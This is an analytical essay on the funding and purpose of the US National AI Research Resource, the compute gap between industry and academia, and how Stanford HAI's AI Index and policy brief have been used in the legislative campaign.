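| Amount | Purpose | Status |
|---|---|---|
| $2.6 billion over six years | The task force's full plan | Proposed in 2023; Congress has not funded it |
| $30 million | NAIRR, in a spending bill for fiscal 2025 | Proposed; no sign that Congress enacted it |
| $35 million over five years | The operations centre | NSF awarded it in 2026 |
| $100 million | Regional computing hubs, ten at first | Separate NSF programme, launched in August 2026 |

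The $30 million figure comes from Sen. Martin Heinrich's office, in *Heinrich, Young, Rounds, Booker Reintroduce Bipartisan Legislation*. The figures for the hubs come from Bennet (2026), in *NSF Launches $100M Program to Expand Regional AI Research Infrastructure*. Bruch (2026), in *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem*, gives the amount of the operations centre's award, which matches the maximum in NSF's call for bids.

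The award comes to $7 million a year, less than 2% of the yearly average in the task force's plan. NSF's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025) bars the centre from spending it on buying or running the computers that researchers use. The award pays for a web portal, user support, training and coordination.

The computing comes from other budgets and from donations. Six national supercomputers took part at the start, including Frontera and Lonestar6 in Texas, according to TACC (2024). By September 2025, 14 other federal agencies and 28 private partners had joined NSF. Researchers therefore receive more than the award pays for, but NAIRR depends on what others choose to contribute.

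### Who has used the Index's finding

The clearest policy use of the model count is in a brief that Stanford HAI published in December 2024. In it, Klyman and colleagues cite the 2024 edition of the Index, which counted 51 notable models from industry in 2023 and 15 from academia. The brief's seven authors include Li and Russell Wald, the institute's executive director, but not Maslej.

Those two numbers are accurate, but the brief leaves out the 21 models that industry and academia produced together that year. It mentions that two models came from government and none from nonprofits, so readers could easily take the list as complete. Universities had a part in at least 36 of the 89 models.

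Klyman and colleagues also write that Gemini Ultra cost Google almost $200 million in computing. The figure is the Index's estimate, based on cloud rental prices, and is probably far more than Google spent.

One of the brief's two most striking comparisons, neither of which comes from the Index, is that companies have "over 1,000x more compute than universities". Klyman and colleagues don't show how they calculated this. The nearest match in the brief is between Meta's plan to buy 350,000 Nvidia H100 chips and Princeton's plan, announced the same week, to buy 300, a ratio of about 1,170 to 1. Other pairs in the brief give very different ratios. xAI's cluster was about 170 times the size of the University of Texas at Austin's purchase, while Microsoft's planned stock was 6,000 times Princeton's. A thousandfold gap is a fair rough figure for a very large company and a single university, but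 it is not a measurement of the gap between industry and academia as a whole.

The other comparison is that companies build models "50x larger". The brief's text applies this only to "many" industry foundation models, but its list of key takeaways omits that qualification. The figure appears to come from Epoch AI's table of notable models. Klyman and colleagues do not explain which models they compared or whether "larger" refers to parameters or training compute.

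They also compare $340 billion of AI investment in 2021 with the $1.5 billion that US agencies gave to academic AI research, a ratio of more than 225 to 1. The gap between public and private money is certainly very large, but this comparison exaggerates it because the first figure covers companies worldwide and the second covers only one government.

Members of Congress have made a similar case without citing the Index. The U.S. House of Representatives' *CREATE AI Act of 2025* (2025) opened with an unsourced finding that the necessary computing and data are often available only to "very large technology companies". The 2026 texts contain no findings. Representative Jay Obernolte, the House sponsor, told the committee in June that advanced research might eventually happen only "behind closed doors" at large companies. Senator Cory Booker said the cost had pushed too many researchers "to the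 sidelines".

Roll Call and FedScoop covered the 2026 bills without mentioning the Index. Heinrich's office credits Stanford HAI for developing the idea of NAIRR rather than for the Index. The Index has given the campaign useful figures, but there is little sign that it has driven the legislation.

Maslej does not appear to have endorsed NAIRR publicly. His remarks about the cost of frontier models fit the campaign's argument, but someone could agree with them and still oppose public spending on computing. Li and Wald have campaigned for NAIRR under their own names, and the 2024 brief carries a notice that it expresses only its authors' views.

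### Whether research is being lost

Klyman and colleagues argue partly from the history of the internet, GPS and the core techniques of modern AI, which came from academic and government laboratories where researchers could work for years without aiming at a product. This history is a good reason to fund public research in general, but it does not show that a shortage of computing is now stopping similar work.

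Klyman and colleagues report that academics who have access to GPUs typically have between one and eight, while company researchers may have thousands. They argue that many academics cannot complete even basic projects that involve building small foundation models. They also expect students to leave for companies where they can learn on larger systems, and they expect companies' lobbyists to gain influence when there are fewer independent experts.

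Some of the Index's own figures, however, show that academic AI research as a whole is not disappearing. Universities still produce most AI publications, and the number of new AI PhDs who stay in academia nearly doubled between 2022 and 2024.

The loss is probably concentrated in work that requires training large models under controlled conditions. To find out whether removing certain documents from the training data makes a model safer, for example, a researcher has to train at least two versions and compare them. Companies can run such experiments, but they do not have to publish the results.

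Academic research is also not the same as research in the public interest. When Klyman and colleagues recommend that universities work in larger teams, one of their examples is Google DeepMind, a company whose AlphaFold system predicts the structure of proteins. AlphaFold earned its developers a Nobel Prize and has greatly benefited the public. The better argument for public computing is that people without a financial stake should be able to check what companies claim about their models.

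Nobody seems to have measured how much of this independent work is missing, which would be hard because a study that no one could afford to run leaves no record. NSF reports that the pilot has supported more than 800 research projects and enabled work that "otherwise may have been difficult or impossible to pursue". The project count is evidence of demand, but to show that the pilot had an effect, NSF would need to compare the researchers who received computing with similar applicants who did not.

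### What the money could buy

The task force's plan averages about $433 million a year. Fortune reported in October 2026 that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned combined capital spending of roughly $740 billion for the year. That total covers more than AI, but NAIRR at its full planned size would equal only about 0.06% of it.

At the rental prices used in the Index, one year of that budget would have paid for GPT-4's final training run more than five times. But if the largest runs cost more than $1 billion by 2027, as projected, a year's budget would cover less than half of one, with nothing left for staff, failed attempts or other users. NAIRR cannot put universities back at the frontier, even if Congress funds the whole plan.

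The same money looks much more useful when spread across many projects. If NSF spent all of it renting H100 chips at an assumed price of $3 an hour, it could keep about 16,500 of them running all year, 55 times as many as Princeton bought. Bruch says the pilot has reached about 900 research teams and educators. If they shared the chips equally, each would have about 18, compared with the one to eight that academics typically have now.

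Klyman and colleagues point to Switzerland's national supercomputing centre, which has more than 10,000 H100s available to academics. The full NAIRR plan would provide about as much computing for a country with almost 40 times as many people. Most American researchers would have much better access than they do now, though the supply would still not be generous.

Interpretability research, which studies how a model works internally, is an especially good candidate for public computing because researchers can do much of it on open-weight models. NSF lists interpretability among NAIRR's goals. DeepSeek's reported costs and Ai2's Olmo suggest that training smaller open models is also feasible. Teaching needs even less computing, since students can learn the main techniques on small models.

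Testing what models can do and how they behave usually needs far less computing than training them. For closed models, the main obstacle is often permission, because the company decides who may test its model, on what terms and with how much detail. NAIRR could help by negotiating access for many researchers at once, and its private partners already contribute some models.

The 2026 bills give evaluation less prominence than the 2025 House bill, which included supporting "testing, benchmarking, and evaluation" among its four stated purposes. Neither 2026 text includes it as a purpose, although both still include testbeds among NAIRR's resources. Heinrich's office nonetheless lists evaluation as a primary goal of the new Senate bill. Both 2026 bills also cover research that merely uses AI, so biologists and physicists would compete for the same computing as people studying AI itself.

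### Objections

The full NAIRR plan would greatly increase what researchers now have for studying AI independently, but it is too small for universities to compete with companies. Some critics would say that it is too small to matter at all, and Klyman and colleagues come close to this view. They note that even the $32 billion a year of federal spending on non-defence AI that a national commission recommended would be less than a tenth of what industry invests. The $7 million a year that NSF has awarded for operations is not enough for either purpose without large contributions from elsewhere.

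A second worry is that public money would go to the same companies whose dominance NAIRR is meant to offset. If NSF rents computing, it pays cloud companies, and if it buys chips, it probably pays Nvidia. Two industry groups, the Information Technology Industry Council and the Business Software Alliance, support the Senate bill. Kelley (2026) names Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft among the pilot's partners in *The National Science Foundation is building out the government's AI research infrastructure*.

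For now, though, the companies are donating resources to the pilot. This creates a different problem, because a company can choose what to give and when to stop, and researchers who depend on its gifts may hesitate to criticise it. Publicly owned supercomputers would reduce that dependence, although the government would still have to buy the chips. The objection therefore supports public ownership and steady appropriations more than it supports abandoning NAIRR, but Congress has been moving towards donations and fees.

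The money might also do more good elsewhere. A university that receives free computing still needs engineers to use it well, and Klyman and colleagues themselves ask for funding for data and staff. Someone who mainly wants independent testing might rather fund the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which evaluates advanced models. Roll Call reported that Congress gave it up to $10 million for fiscal 2026, and that Obernolte thought even $20 million a year was too little. An extra $80 million would transform that office but add less than a fifth to the budget of a fully funded NAIRR. But one government office will pursue fewer questions than hundreds of university teams, and it needs universities to train its staff.

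Better evaluation of NAIRR itself would help settle this. The 2025 House bill required periodic independent assessments. The 2026 House text drops them and instead has the organisation that runs NAIRR review its own performance each year. It also makes the permanent resource conditional on NSF's director judging NSF's own pilot a success, without defining success. The Senate bill provides for an advisory committee, but NSF's director would set it up.

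### Whether the Index is independent

Stanford HAI has an interest in how the Index describes universities, because it campaigns for NAIRR, which Stanford researchers would be eligible to use. AI companies also have interests, and they help fund the Index and have people on its steering committee. It is hard to predict how they would influence the Index, because a company may want investors to think it dominates AI and regulators to think it has plenty of competition.

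The model count is somewhat protected from bias because Epoch AI selects the notable models under published criteria, and anyone can check its records. Stanford HAI has also published findings that do not suit its campaign. In the 2024 edition, it reported that the gap between industry and academia had slightly narrowed. In the 2026 edition, it challenged the idea of a "brain drain" from universities, less than two years after its own policy brief called the brain drain "noticeable across the country".

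Stanford HAI still chooses which figures to highlight and how to describe them. It uses the word "frontier" loosely, which makes the count sound more relevant to the campaign than it is. The brief was at fault for omitting the 21 collaborations, since the Index had reported them.

Relying on Epoch AI also carries a risk, because it supplies both the model counts and the training-cost estimates. A flaw in its data could affect both the claim that companies dominate and the claim that expense explains why. The best check from outside the database is the benchmark comparison by Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson, in which companies also led.
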